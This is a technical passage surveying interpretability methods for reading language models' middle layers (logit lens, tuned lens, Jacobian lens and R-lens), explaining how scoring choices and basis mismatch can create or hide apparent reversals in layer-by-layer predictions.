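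When every token of a longer answer is scored, the total depends on the answer's length. Da Silva and colleagues found this problem in the published results for DoLa, a method that tries to make models more truthful by contrasting the last layer's probabilities with an earlier layer's. The original evaluation added up raw contrast scores over all the tokens in an answer without first converting them into probabilities. Longer answers get higher totals when such scores are mostly positive and lower totals when they are mostly negative. DoLa had appeared to raise a Llama model's score on one TruthfulQA measure from 0.41 to 0.64, but with proper probabilities the score rose only to 0.52. In a layer-by-layer plot, if the typical sign of the scores changed between layers, long answers could rank higher at one layer and short ones at the next.

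Finally, the answer may not be the next thing the model writes. Ruscio and Thompson found that models without chat training often began with an introductory word when the prompt contained no examples. A low rank for the answer at that position is not an error, because the answer might follow a few words later. After they added three worked examples to each prompt, at least 94.7% of each model's fully correct responses began with an accepted answer token. Phi-4-Reasoning's underscores on the family stories show what can happen when a prompt does not lead the model to begin with the answer.

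### Raw and calibrated accuracy

A model can also favour one label regardless of the question. Suppose it gives "True" a probability of 0.9 when two sentences mean the same thing and 0.6 when they don't. It always chooses "True", so its raw accuracy on a balanced dataset is 50%, even though its probabilities separate the two cases perfectly. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) therefore uses calibrated accuracy. With two labels, this measure counts an answer as correct if the right label's probability is above that label's median over the dataset. In the example, calibrated accuracy is 100%.

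If the bias towards "True" disappeared at a middle layer and then returned, raw accuracy would rise to 100% and fall back to 50%, while calibrated accuracy stayed at 100% throughout. The fall in raw accuracy matters because the model would end up giving wrong answers, but the information that separates the cases would remain throughout. Calibrated accuracy can also be high at a middle layer even if the right label does not rank first there.

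Halawi and colleagues studied prompts with wrongly labelled examples and checked whether the late drops in accuracy they found depended on calibration. Without calibration, GPT-J's accuracy in the early layers was much noisier and sometimes no better than the baseline, but the late drop remained on most of their 16 datasets. The wording of the prompt mattered more. On a set of film-review sentences, accuracy rose and then fell with 10 of 15 prompt formats. Four formats did not show this pattern, and one gave poor results even with correctly labelled examples.

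### Checks for a reported reversal

These checks cover only the scoring. A lens that misreads a middle layer could still produce a reversal that passes all of them.

1. The last layer's reading matches the model's real top token on every prompt, apart from exact ties. For a trained lens that skips the last layer, the final point on the plot comes from the model's own output.
2. The drop exceeds a minimum size that the researchers set in advance. It appears in individual trajectories and not only in a mean rank.
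3. The plot shows the answer's logit relative to both its strongest rival and the vocabulary average. A falling rank with a steady score against the average means that rivals overtook the answer.
4. If only the probability falls, the researchers repeat the measurement with the earlier layer's normalisation scale. A fall that then disappears came from a longer vector.
5. No other spelling or accepted name of the answer rises as the tracked token falls.
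6. When the model answers correctly from the same prompt format, its first token is normally the start of the answer.
7. For multiple-choice questions, the answer options rank near the top of the full vocabulary at the layers in question.
8. A fall in accuracy persists across several prompt formats, and the researchers report both raw and calibrated figures.

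## Do middle layers use different coordinates from the output?

The logit lens decodes every middle layer as though it were the last. If a middle layer represents the answer along a different direction from the answer's row in the unembedding, the lens gives the answer a low score even though the layer encodes it. This decoding error is called basis mismatch, and its proposed cause is representational drift, a gradual change with depth in how the residual stream encodes the same information.

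Two dimensions are enough to show how a mismatch can create a reversal. Suppose the answer's row in the unembedding is (1, 0), a rival's row is (0, 1), and the state always has length 1. The model stores the answer at an angle of 0 degrees at one layer, 60 degrees at the next and 0 degrees at the one after. The lens takes the dot product of the state with each row:

| Angle | State | Answer's score | Rival's score |
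|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0 |
| 60° | (0.50, 0.87) | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 0° | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0 |

The rival scores higher than the answer at the second layer, although the state holds the same information at all three layers. A decoder that rotated the second layer's state back by 60 degrees would give the answer a score of 1.0 and the rival 0 at every layer.

A single prompt isn't enough to tell whether a layer has changed coordinates or responded to evidence for the rival token. Either could add (−0.50, 0.87) to the state, moving it from 0 to 60 degrees. Other prompts can separate the two cases. If the layer rotates every state by 60 degrees, the state for a prompt whose correct token is the rival moves from 90 to 150 degrees. The lens then gives the rival 0.50 and the other token −0.87, so it ranks the rival first on both prompts. Across a dataset, a mismatch like this would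 make the lens favour certain tokens whatever the prompt.

### Evidence that the coordinates change

Belrose and colleagues measured this kind of bias. For each layer, they averaged the lens's probabilities over many positions in a text and compared them with the model's final probabilities, averaged the same way. Averaging removes errors that cancel out across positions and leaves the systematic ones. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A divergence of 4 bits means that, for tokens drawn from the final output's average distribution, the final output's probability is 16 times the lens's on (geometric) average. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits.

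With a bias this large, a token's rise or fall need not reflect anything in the prompt. If the lens assigns "the" too low a probability at layer 10 on all text, we can predict its later rise without seeing the prompt. In two other models, BLOOM 560M and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction at more than half of the layers was often the current input token. The middle-layer vectors may well resemble that token, but it is rarely a plausible next token.

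Outlier dimensions cause part of the problem. These are a few coordinates that vary far more than the rest and appear at some layers but not others. In Pythia 12B, two appear at layer 4. Suppose an answer's score is 1.0 higher than a rival's before normalisation, and a layer then changes one coordinate of the hidden state from 0 to 10. If the rival's row in the unembedding has an entry of 0.2 for that coordinate and the answer's row has 0, the rival's score rises by 2.0 and becomes the higher of the two. The answer's score is higher again once a later layer cancels that coordinate.

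Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of different layers, which describe how the coordinates vary together. After they removed the two outlier dimensions, the matrices grew steadily less alike as the distance between layers increased, and the last layer often differed sharply from the ones before it. A decoder trained for one layer tended to work worse on layers whose covariances differed more. The Spearman correlation between the similarity of two layers' covariances and the drop in the decoder's performance was −0.78, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings.

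Gradual drift explains answers that appear late better than answers that rise and fall. If the angle in the example shrank steadily from 60 to 40, 20 and 0 degrees, the answer's score would be 0.50, 0.77, 0.94 and 1.0, while the rival's would be 0.87, 0.64, 0.34 and 0. The answer would overtake its rival once and stay ahead. A dip requires the coordinates to move away from those of the output and back again, or an abrupt change such as an outlier. With thousands of tokens, a steadily turning state can also pass close to a third token's row, so the answer may slip a few places in the ranking while its own score rises. Moving the coordinates away and back also takes large changes to the state. To turn the state by 60 degrees, a layer must add a vector as long as the state itself, and weight decay discourages changes of that size unless they serve some purpose.

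The answer can also be hard to read because it lies in directions that barely affect any token's score. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) measured how closely the state aligns with the rows of the unembedding as Llama-2-70B translates words into Chinese. Their measure, "token energy", is the average squared cosine between the state and every row, divided by the same average for the rows themselves. Its square root stayed around 20% until layer 70 of 80, then climbed to 30%. They suggest that the middle layers hold an abstract concept along with information about context and target language, and that the last layers discard what isn't needed to predict the next token. Low token energy means the state could hold information that the lens can't detect, but it doesn't show that the answer is part of that information.

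### How the tuned lens corrects the reading

In an early fix, nostalgebraist ran the middle state through the model's last layer before unembedding it. This helped only partly, since GPT-Neo-2.7B's readings on a sample text still made no sense before layer 21. Belrose and colleagues instead built the tuned lens, a trained version of the logit lens with two changes.

The logit lens replaces everything the later layers would add with zero. But those layers may add much the same vector on every prompt, in which case every middle state lacks it. The first change is therefore to replace zero with a learned offset $b_\ell$:

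$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

An offset can't undo a rotation. In the two-dimensional example, the state at 60 degrees needs (0.50, −0.87) to return to 0 degrees, while the state at 150 degrees needs (0.87, 0.50) to return to 90. No single vector does both. The second change is a learned matrix $A_\ell$, which can rotate, stretch and mix coordinates:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

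For the example, the right choice is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.50 & 0.87 \\ -0.87 & 0.50 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = 0,$$

which sends (0.50, 0.87) to (1, 0) and (−0.87, 0.50) to (0, 1).

Nobody knows the correct matrix for a real layer, so training has to find it. With the model's own weights frozen, the procedure minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,q_\ell(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

over $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$. Here $x$ is a piece of text, $p$ is the model's final distribution, $q_\ell$ is the tuned lens's distribution at layer $\ell$, and $D$ is the KL divergence. Training starts from the plain logit lens, with $A_\ell$ set to leave the vector unchanged, and a penalty discourages it from moving far from there. It took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The target is the model's output and not the true next word because a decoder trained on the truth might learn to work out things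 that the model hadn't.

Belrose and colleagues judged the readings by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a distribution predicts the actual next token. Across the Pythia models and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth, and its perplexity tended to fall smoothly from layer to layer. The tuned lens also had much less bias than the logit lens in GPT-Neo-2.7B. So some of the slow and uneven progress in average logit-lens curves came from decoding error.

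Predictions for individual inputs still change unevenly across layers, as Balogh's readings of GPT-2 Small showed. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* applied the tuned lens to Pythia-6.9B on multiple-choice questions. The four answer letters reached the top ranks in the first half of the layers, but which letter ranked highest kept changing after that.

### Does the model use what the tuned lens reads?

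A trained decoder might predict the output from features that the model ignores. To check, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in a middle layer of Pythia 410M whose removal most changed the tuned lens's prediction. They then removed each direction from the model's hidden state and measured how much the final output changed. The effects on the lens and the model had a Spearman correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. Even the directions that hardly affected the lens had some effect on the model, so the lens may miss features that the model uses.

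Another experiment tested whether the lens and the output change in the same way. In Pythia 160M, the researchers replaced the state's content along a layer's ten most influential directions with content from a different text. They compared the resulting change in the lens's distribution with the change in the model's. The two agreed better at later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. So a swap that makes "dog" more likely in the lens tends to make it more likely in the output too. Both experiments average over many texts in small models, so they support the lens in general but don't confirm any particular dip.

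Activation patching on a larger model, Pythia-6.9B, supports some of what the tuned lens shows. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* copied states from a run on a film-review question, answered with "positive" or "negative", into a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when the copied state came from an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it came from a later one. The switch happened at about the layer where, in the tuned lens, the permitted answers had filled the top ranks. Patching doesn't use the lens, so this agreement is good evidence that the lens places that stage at the right depth, though it doesn't validate the later changes in which letter ranked first.

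Results on newer models are mixed. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scored how well each lens detected a target at each layer. At layer 22 of a Gemma model, the tuned lens raised the score on geography questions from 0.260 to 0.698. At what the study calls the final layer of a Qwen model, the logit lens scored 0.002 and the tuned lens scored 0.576. The study attributes the Qwen failure to the logit lens, and a similar anomaly in Gemma, which the tuned lens didn't fix, to a different kind of representation. Basis mismatch can't explain either result if the readings were taken after the last layer, where the logit lens is exact. The Qwen result could come from normalising the state twice, an error the tuned lens could learn to undo.

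### The lens learns to anticipate the output

The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, even if the state at that layer still favours something else. Wendler and colleagues therefore avoided it when testing whether Llama-2 passes through English before producing a Chinese word. A tuned lens would learn to map an English-like state directly to the Chinese word, which would hide the English stage.

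*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compares three lenses on Anthropic's Claude models. On a question that required the model to identify Mars before answering "red", the tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 on, with "Mars" only lower in its ranking. The logit lens and the paper's Jacobian lens, which is built from the model's derivatives, both showed "Mars" before "red". The tuned lens was the best of the three at predicting the output at every depth, but the worst at revealing known intermediate steps. A survey by Barez and colleagues also warns of this problem.

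In roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's advantage came almost entirely from its offset. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the offset, the tuned lens's readings became nearly identical to the logit lens's. The offset is the same for every prompt, so a lens that relies on it mostly ignores the input. The single distribution with the lowest average KL divergence from a set of distributions is their mean, so such a lens does best by giving the model's average output, and its top guess will be a very common token.

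This casts doubt on some apparent reversals in early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that more than 75% of the tuned lens's top guesses at Pythia-6.9B's first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about 33% of the model's final predictions. Later layers overturned nearly 80% of those common early guesses. The study interprets them as the model's own statistical guesses and supports this with further tests of the lens. But if the lens behaves in Pythia as it does in Claude, many of these guesses come from the offset. In that case, a correct "the" that ranks first at layer 1 but not at layer 5 may never have been the model's prediction.

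A lens that anticipates the output can also hide a real reversal. Suppose many prompts lead to the same middle state, which favours "Paris", but the later layers produce the wrong answer, "Lyon", for 80% of them. The lens that best matches the final outputs will rank "Lyon" first at the middle layer, so the plot will show steady movement towards "Lyon" and no reversal. If the later layers produce "Lyon" for only 1% of the prompts, the lens will learn to read the middle state as "Paris", and the plot will show the switch to "Lyon" where it happens. A tuned lens is therefore most likely to hide errors that are common in its training text and predictable from the middle state.

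In at least one case, predictions still get worse in the late layers after this kind of training. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six models sequences of 20,000 letters from hidden Markov models, random processes that move between unseen states and emit letters with probabilities that depend on the state. The correct probabilities for the next letter are known exactly, but the researchers trained a tuned lens only on the models' own outputs for these sequences. The lens's predictions from early and middle layers were closer to the correct probabilities than the models' final outputs were. The researchers suggest that expectations from ordinary text may dominate in the later layers.

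The decline is slight, and the lens may exaggerate it. If the later layers add errors that an affine map can't predict from the middle state, training the lens averages those errors out, and the lens can then give better predictions than the model was going to make. But the middle state must contain enough information for the better prediction, so the later layers didn't fully use it. The decline is measured by distance from the correct probabilities, so the most likely letter may not have changed.

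A lens that predicts the output better isn't always more useful. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* tested all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B to find the best one at which to add a vector that pushes the output towards a chosen answer. The layer where the logit lens scored highest was at or near the best layer for four of five kinds of task, but this was true of the tuned lens only for geography. For analogies, the tuned lens's highest-scoring layer was three layers off, and adding the vector there produced 8% of the best effect. *LatentLens* (2026) compared the two lenses at the positions where a model processes parts of an image. The share of readings that were interpretable was 1.8 percentage points higher with the tuned lens than with the logit lens for one pairing of language model and image encoder, and lower for the other three.

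### One map for every prompt

The tuned lens applies the same affine map (a matrix and an offset) to every state at a layer. That is enough if the layer uses the same coordinates on all prompts. Suppose a model rotates its states by +60 degrees on questions and by −60 degrees on statements. If two tokens have unit-length states at 0 and 90 degrees before the rotation, the first token's states end up at 60 and −60 degrees, and the second token's at 150 and 30 degrees. The line joining the first pair crosses the line joining the second at (0.5, 0.5). An affine lens that decoded all four states correctly would have to score each token above the other at that point, which is impossible. Any affine lens will therefore give the wrong token on at least one kind of prompt, and may show a false reversal there.

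Averaging each token's two states hides the problem. The means are (0.50, 0) for the first token and (0, 0.50) for the second, and the plain logit lens decodes both correctly.

Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, found that changes between layers are closer to affine for averaged states than for individual ones. Quemy fitted the best affine map from each layer of Pythia-160M to the next, then checked how much better a small neural network could predict the change. The network's advantage measures the non-affine part of the step. For 64,000 individual states, the non-affine share had a median of 17% across the model's 12 steps and ranged from 2% to 25%. When Quemy averaged the states at all positions just before the same next word, such as "dog", the share was only about 3%. An affine lens can therefore look accurate on average curves but be inaccurate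 for the individual trajectories in which reversals occur.

The 17% describes a single step between neighbouring layers in a small model, so it is not an error rate for the tuned lens. The lens has to bridge all the remaining layers, but it needs to recover only what affects the prediction. Some of the non-affine part is also computation, which a lens should not reproduce. If a layer computes that the capital of France is Paris, a decoder flexible enough to copy that layer would show "Paris" before the model had computed it. A more flexible decoder removes more of the mismatch but makes it harder to tell when the model computed its answer.

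### Two decoders, opposite readings

The choice of decoder can determine where reversals appear. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied Huginn-3.5B, a model that runs the same four blocks of layers repeatedly before two final blocks, called the coda, produce the output. With 16 repetitions, a state passes through 68 blocks in total. Lu and colleagues gave the model short arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2 and decoded every state both with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which first ran the state through the coda.

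With the logit lens, the model's eventual answer ranked well after most blocks but much worse after the fourth block of each cycle. With the coda lens, it ranked best after the fourth block and poorly after the others. One state from the fourth block gave "inc", "unity" and "friendships" among its top five tokens with the logit lens, and "6", "5" and "1" with the coda lens. A state from the first block gave "5", "3" and "1" with the logit lens, and "answer" and "clarification" with the coda lens.

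The answer's rank thus rose and fell regularly under each decoder, but the two decoders showed it worsening at different blocks. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth block differs because its output has to work as input to both the next cycle and the coda. The oscillation disappeared when they compared only states from the same block, using the third block for the logit lens and the fourth for the coda lens. The answer's rank then improved quickly over the first few cycles. The plots show average ranks, which a few extreme values can distort, but the decoders' top five tokens also differed. After the fourth block, nearly all of them were the beginnings of numbers with the coda lens, while almost none were with the logit lens. Most language models don't reuse their layers, so this is an extreme case of mismatch and doesn't show how common mismatch is.

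### Which reversals could a mismatch explain?

Basis mismatch is most plausible as an explanation when the dip recovers in later layers. A dip caused by a fixed change of coordinates should occur at the same layer and favour the same wrong tokens on many prompts. It should also shrink or disappear with a decoder fitted to that layer. If a dip occurs on one prompt but not on others with the same answer and format, it needs a different explanation, unless the coordinates vary with the prompt.

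Mismatched coordinates are a weaker explanation when the correct answer ranks first at a middle layer but not at the output. The reading after the last layer is exact, so a misreading would have to have produced the earlier lead. A misread state would rarely rank the correct answer first in the full vocabulary by chance, unless the answer was a very common word or had just appeared in the prompt. If only four answer letters are compared, this would happen about a quarter of the time. Some of these losses also appear with a different decoder. For example, Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to reproduce the late drop in accuracy that Halawi and colleagues had found after misleading examples.

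A mismatch with the unembedding also can't explain changes in measurements that don't use the unembedding, such as the early fall in Rana's readability measure in at least one model.

Recovering the answer with a better decoder at the layer of a dip doesn't prove that the dip was false, because the later layers may not use the information the decoder reads. A stronger test is to patch the state from that layer into a run on a different question. If the model then gives the first question's answer, the patched state carried that answer in a form the later layers could use, even if the lens didn't decode it. If the model doesn't, the state may have lost the answer, or the later layers may have drawn on the new question instead.

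## Do lenses built from the model's own derivatives remove the reversals?

Training a lens to match a model's output corrects its coordinates, but also trains it to predict the answer early. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which avoids this training. Its matrix is computed from the model's derivatives, which describe how the final state responds to small changes in a middle state.

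### From derivatives to a ranking

Suppose we add 0.01 to one coordinate of a middle state and run the remaining layers. If a coordinate of the final state rises by 0.02, its derivative with respect to the middle coordinate is about 2. The Jacobian is the matrix of these derivatives for every pair of middle and final coordinates. For GPT-2 Small, it has 768 rows and 768 columns.

A change at token position $t$ can affect the final state at that position and, through attention, at every later position $t'$. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobians over all these pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, which gave one matrix per layer:

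$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

To read a state, they multiply it by this matrix and then decode it as usual:

$$\mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reports that the published code differs slightly from the formula. The code skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, whose states are atypical, and sums the effects on later positions instead of averaging them. If every pair of positions counts equally, summing only multiplies the matrix by a constant, which the normalisation removes.

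The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix $I$, which leaves every vector unchanged. At a single position, the final state is the middle state plus everything the later layers add, so its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell} = I + \frac{\partial}{\partial h_\ell}\sum_{k=\ell}^{L-1} F_k(h_k).$$

The $I$ represents the state carried forward by the residual stream, and the second term is how the later layers respond to a change in that state. The logit lens keeps only the $I$, while the J-lens also includes the average response.

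The J-lens can correct a basis mismatch. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a layer rotated the answer's direction by 60 degrees, which made a rival appear stronger. If the later layers rotate every state back by 60 degrees, their Jacobian is that reverse rotation. The J-lens applies it and ranks the answer first, so the false dip disappears.

However, unlike the tuned lens, the J-lens has no offset. If the later layers turn a state $h$ into $Ah + b$, the derivative is $A$, so the J-lens leaves out $b$. When $b$ raises the score of a common token such as "the" on every prompt, the J-lens ranks that token too low until the layers that add $b$ have run.

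Gurnee and colleagues took derivatives of the second-to-last layer's state in Claude Sonnet 4.5, their main test model, because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier. A plot of these readings would miss any switch in the last layer unless its final point came from the model's own output.

### A leading word may never come next

Because the lens averages over later positions, a direction in the state that makes "orange" more likely ten tokens later counts as much as one that makes it more likely immediately. The top-ranked token is therefore one that, across many contexts, the state tends to make the model output at some point, though the model may never output it in the current context.

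Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook", in the middle of "crookedly", the J-lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers. In the last layers, "edly" ranked first instead, as the model shifted to predicting the rest of the word.

The same thing happened with the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply". The model only counted to five. Until the last few layers, words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" ranked near the top of the J-lens output, along with "halfway" and "done", which seemed to track progress through the count. In those last layers, the next output token replaced them.

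Plotted by layer, "consciousness" would peak and then fall, while the number the model was about to output would rise late. Neither pattern would indicate a mistake. A reversal under the J-lens therefore needs a different interpretation from one under the logit lens, because a word can drop in rank when the model shifts from representing material it may use later to representing the token it must output now.

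This also makes the J-lens a poor predictor of the next token. Through most of the network, its readings were further from the model's output than even those of the logit lens.

### Three ranges of depth

Gurnee and colleagues express layer numbers as percentages of the model's depth, so "layer 38" is 38% of the way through. They found three ranges in Claude Sonnet 4.5:

- Up to about 38%, the readings are mostly noise, and the top token almost never matches the model's next token.
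- From about 38% to 92%, a few tokens stand out clearly. They often name concepts the model is using, and the same token tends to stay on top across neighbouring positions.
- After about 92%, the readings switch to the next token, and their agreement with the output rises steeply.

The researchers derived these boundaries from the J-lens itself, so they looked for the first boundary with a measurement that doesn't use the lens. They blended the input vectors of two country names, in varying proportions, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the model's state moved gradually from one country to the other as the blend changed. From about 38% of depth, it stayed close to one country and then switched sharply to the other. Something in the model seems to change at that depth, but the experiment doesn't show that earlier layers hold no readable words.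 The paper leaves open whether the early noise comes from the model or the lens.

Within the middle range, the top-ranked word can change because the model has reached the next step of a computation. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. Under the J-lens, the intermediate result 21 reached rank 1 first, 42 replaced it about 8% of the model's depth later, and 49 reached rank 1 only in the final layers. Activation patching showed that these numbers affected the computation at the same depths, so 21 lost the top rank because the calculation had progressed.

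These readings cover only 25 evenly spaced layers per model, so a dip that lasts a layer or two could fall between them.

### Does it read more than the other lenses?

To compare the J-lens with the logit and tuned lenses, Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires the model to work out a known word that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. One set has two-step questions like the earlier one about Mars. The others involve arithmetic, rhymes, misspelled words, prompts in other languages, and passages that hint at an unnamed concept.

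They counted how often each lens placed the known word among its top $k$ tokens at any layer, and combined the results for many values of $k into a score. A lens that always ranked the word first would score 1. The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for the two-step questions and the hinted concepts, and larger for the other four. The tuned lens came last, and scored near zero on the rhymes and hinted concepts, where the next token, which it predicts, was only a line break or a full stop.

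*The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, reports a similar result from its own run of the six tests. The J-lens beat the logit lens on all six. On the misspelled-words test, the J-lens scored 0.781 and the logit lens scored 0.432. Roughly the first third of the layers was noisy in this run too.

But these scores use the best layer for each word, so a higher score doesn't mean fewer reversals. A lens that shows "Mars" at one layer and loses it at the next gets the same score as one that shows it through half the network.

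Interventions give better evidence that the words are part of the computation. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens direction for the intermediate word in two-step questions, the model's output changed about twice as much as when they removed the corresponding logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. When they replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the model answered that the animal that spins webs has 6 legs instead of 8. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

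### What an average derivative measures

The J-lens is easiest to justify if it approximates the best linear prediction of the final state. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, showed when the two coincide. If $f$ is the function from a middle state $h$ to the average of the final states at the current and later positions, and $h$ has a Gaussian (normal) distribution, then

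$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

The left side is the average Jacobian. The right side is the matrix that a least-squares fit would find.

For $f(x) = x^3$, the average derivative and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3 if $x$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. If $x$ is always 1 or −1, the average derivative is still 3, but the best-fitting line has a slope of 1. The average derivative can therefore be a poor estimate of the later layers' overall effect when the states are not Gaussian. Even the best linear map misses any curvature in $f$. Yan and colleagues measured both errors in Qwen3-8B and found that they shrank as the layer approached the output, which may explain why the earliest readings are the worst.

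They also found that a small share of position pairs dominates the average. To test which pairs matter, they built versions of the lens from different subsets of them. The second column below is the average number of consecutive layers, counting back from the last, in which the true next token ranked first. The third is the average number of layer-and-position readings with a known intermediate word in the top ten.

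| Position pairs in the average | Final layers with the next token first | Readings that show an intermediate word |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.7 |
| Strongest 20% | 1.00 | 22.1 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.1 |
| Later positions only | 0.63 | 15.0 |

Keeping only the strongest 20% of pairs raised the number of readings that showed an intermediate word by 18%, with the model unchanged. Some of a word's movements into and out of the top ten must therefore depend on how researchers build the lens.

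Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that the states of real language models are far from Gaussian, and that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians in the average. The earlier example of a model that rotates its states by +60 degrees on questions and −60 degrees on statements shows how badly this can go. If later layers undo both rotations, their Jacobian, averaged over equal numbers of questions and statements, is

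$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}0.50&0.87\\-0.87&0.50\end{pmatrix}+\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}0.50&-0.87\\0.87&0.50\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.50&0\\0&0.50\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is half the identity matrix, and normalisation removes the factor of one half, so the J-lens gives the same readings as the logit lens, including any false dips.

Ostrow and colleagues express what survives the averaging as a product. For a direction $v$ of length 1,

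$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the final state's response to a small change along $v$. The other two factors run from 0 to 1 and measure how consistent the response is across later positions ($\rho_\tau$) and across contexts ($\rho_c$). For example, if a change along $v$ pushes the final state one way at one position and the opposite way at the next, the responses cancel and $\rho_\tau$ is 0. The lens would then miss $v$ even if the model relied on it.

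They tested the theory on small transformers trained to predict sequences with known hidden variables. When they varied how consistently each variable affected later positions, the J-lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in all but one case. In four larger open models, the leading J-lens directions had more consistent effects than random directions, though the researchers examined only each model's middle layer.

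In theory, the J-lens could create a dip. Suppose the answer starts out in a form that raises its score at many later positions, and a layer then converts it into a form that affects only the next token. Its effect becomes less consistent across positions, so the J-lens may rank the answer lower just as the model gets closer to outputting it. No one has yet traced an observed dip to this cause.

### Distance from the target

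The averages also cancel more as the two layers get farther apart. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) applied the lens to Qwen3.6-27B at a layer 39 layers from the target state, whose derivatives the lens uses. The lens's top token matched the model's output only 2% of the time. Yet on a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the lens still recovered "Italy", which wasn't in the prompt. Wang and Reid conclude that a few directions remain consistent over long distances while most of the state becomes unreadable.

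In Ouro-2.6B, which runs the same 48 layers four times, this made concepts seem to appear much later than they did. With the final state as the target, the J-lens showed only punctuation throughout the first three passes. When Wang and Reid used the end of each pass as a target, they found meaningful words from the second pass on.

Using several targets can create a different problem. The layer just before a target is one step from it, but the next layer may be dozens of steps from its own target. An answer could then drop in rank between the two layers because its signal has further to travel, even if the state has hardly changed. Wang and Reid therefore compare readings only at matched distances from their targets.

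They also studied Huginn, the model in which the logit lens and coda lens placed the answer's dips at different blocks. With a target at the end of every repetition, the J-lens detected a roughly constant number of concepts throughout the repeated blocks. This suggests that the ups and downs came from the decoders, but the count doesn't show whether the answer's own rank stayed steady.

### A failed replication and a revised lens

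In an independent replication on GPT-2, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's final top token on 60 prompts. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. In GPT-2 Small, its median rank over the first nine layers was 11,184, 12,717, 9,493, 3,596, 4,351, 1,756, 2,035, 457 and 405, while the logit lens's median was never worse than 43. The J-lens median worsened from one layer to the next three times, but only by 14% to 21%, which means little at such poor ranks.

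Part of this result is unsurprising, since Gurnee and colleagues had also found the J-lens worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token. The logit lens also works fairly well on GPT-2, so there may be little mismatch to correct. But the J-lens also did worse when the test looked for tokens up to five positions ahead, which it should be better at finding. The replication didn't test whether the J-lens could find intermediate words.

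In the replication, the J-lens's readings also depended heavily on how it was fitted. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each prompt improved its typical rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, which was still far behind the logit lens. In another informal comparison, the J-lens helped on some architectures and made no difference on others, regardless of model size. This may be because some models keep nearly the same coordinates across layers, which would make the average Jacobian close to a multiple of the identity.

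A variant called the R-lens changes how the derivatives pass backwards through each layer, so that errors build up less. For example, it treats the scale in each normalisation as a constant, although the scale depends on the state. In the first tests, this made early readings much clearer in all but the smallest models. At the word "sushi" in a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens showed it only at layer 14. Removing R-lens directions from the first half of the layers usually reduced accuracy more than removing J-lens directions, so at least some of these early words seem to affect the model's answers. The J-lens's early noise is therefore less likely to reflect a lack of readable content.

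The clearer readings can also add reversals. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. In some such cases, the word appears only in early layers and then fades, so an R-lens plot would show a peak followed by a decline that is absent from the J-lens plot.

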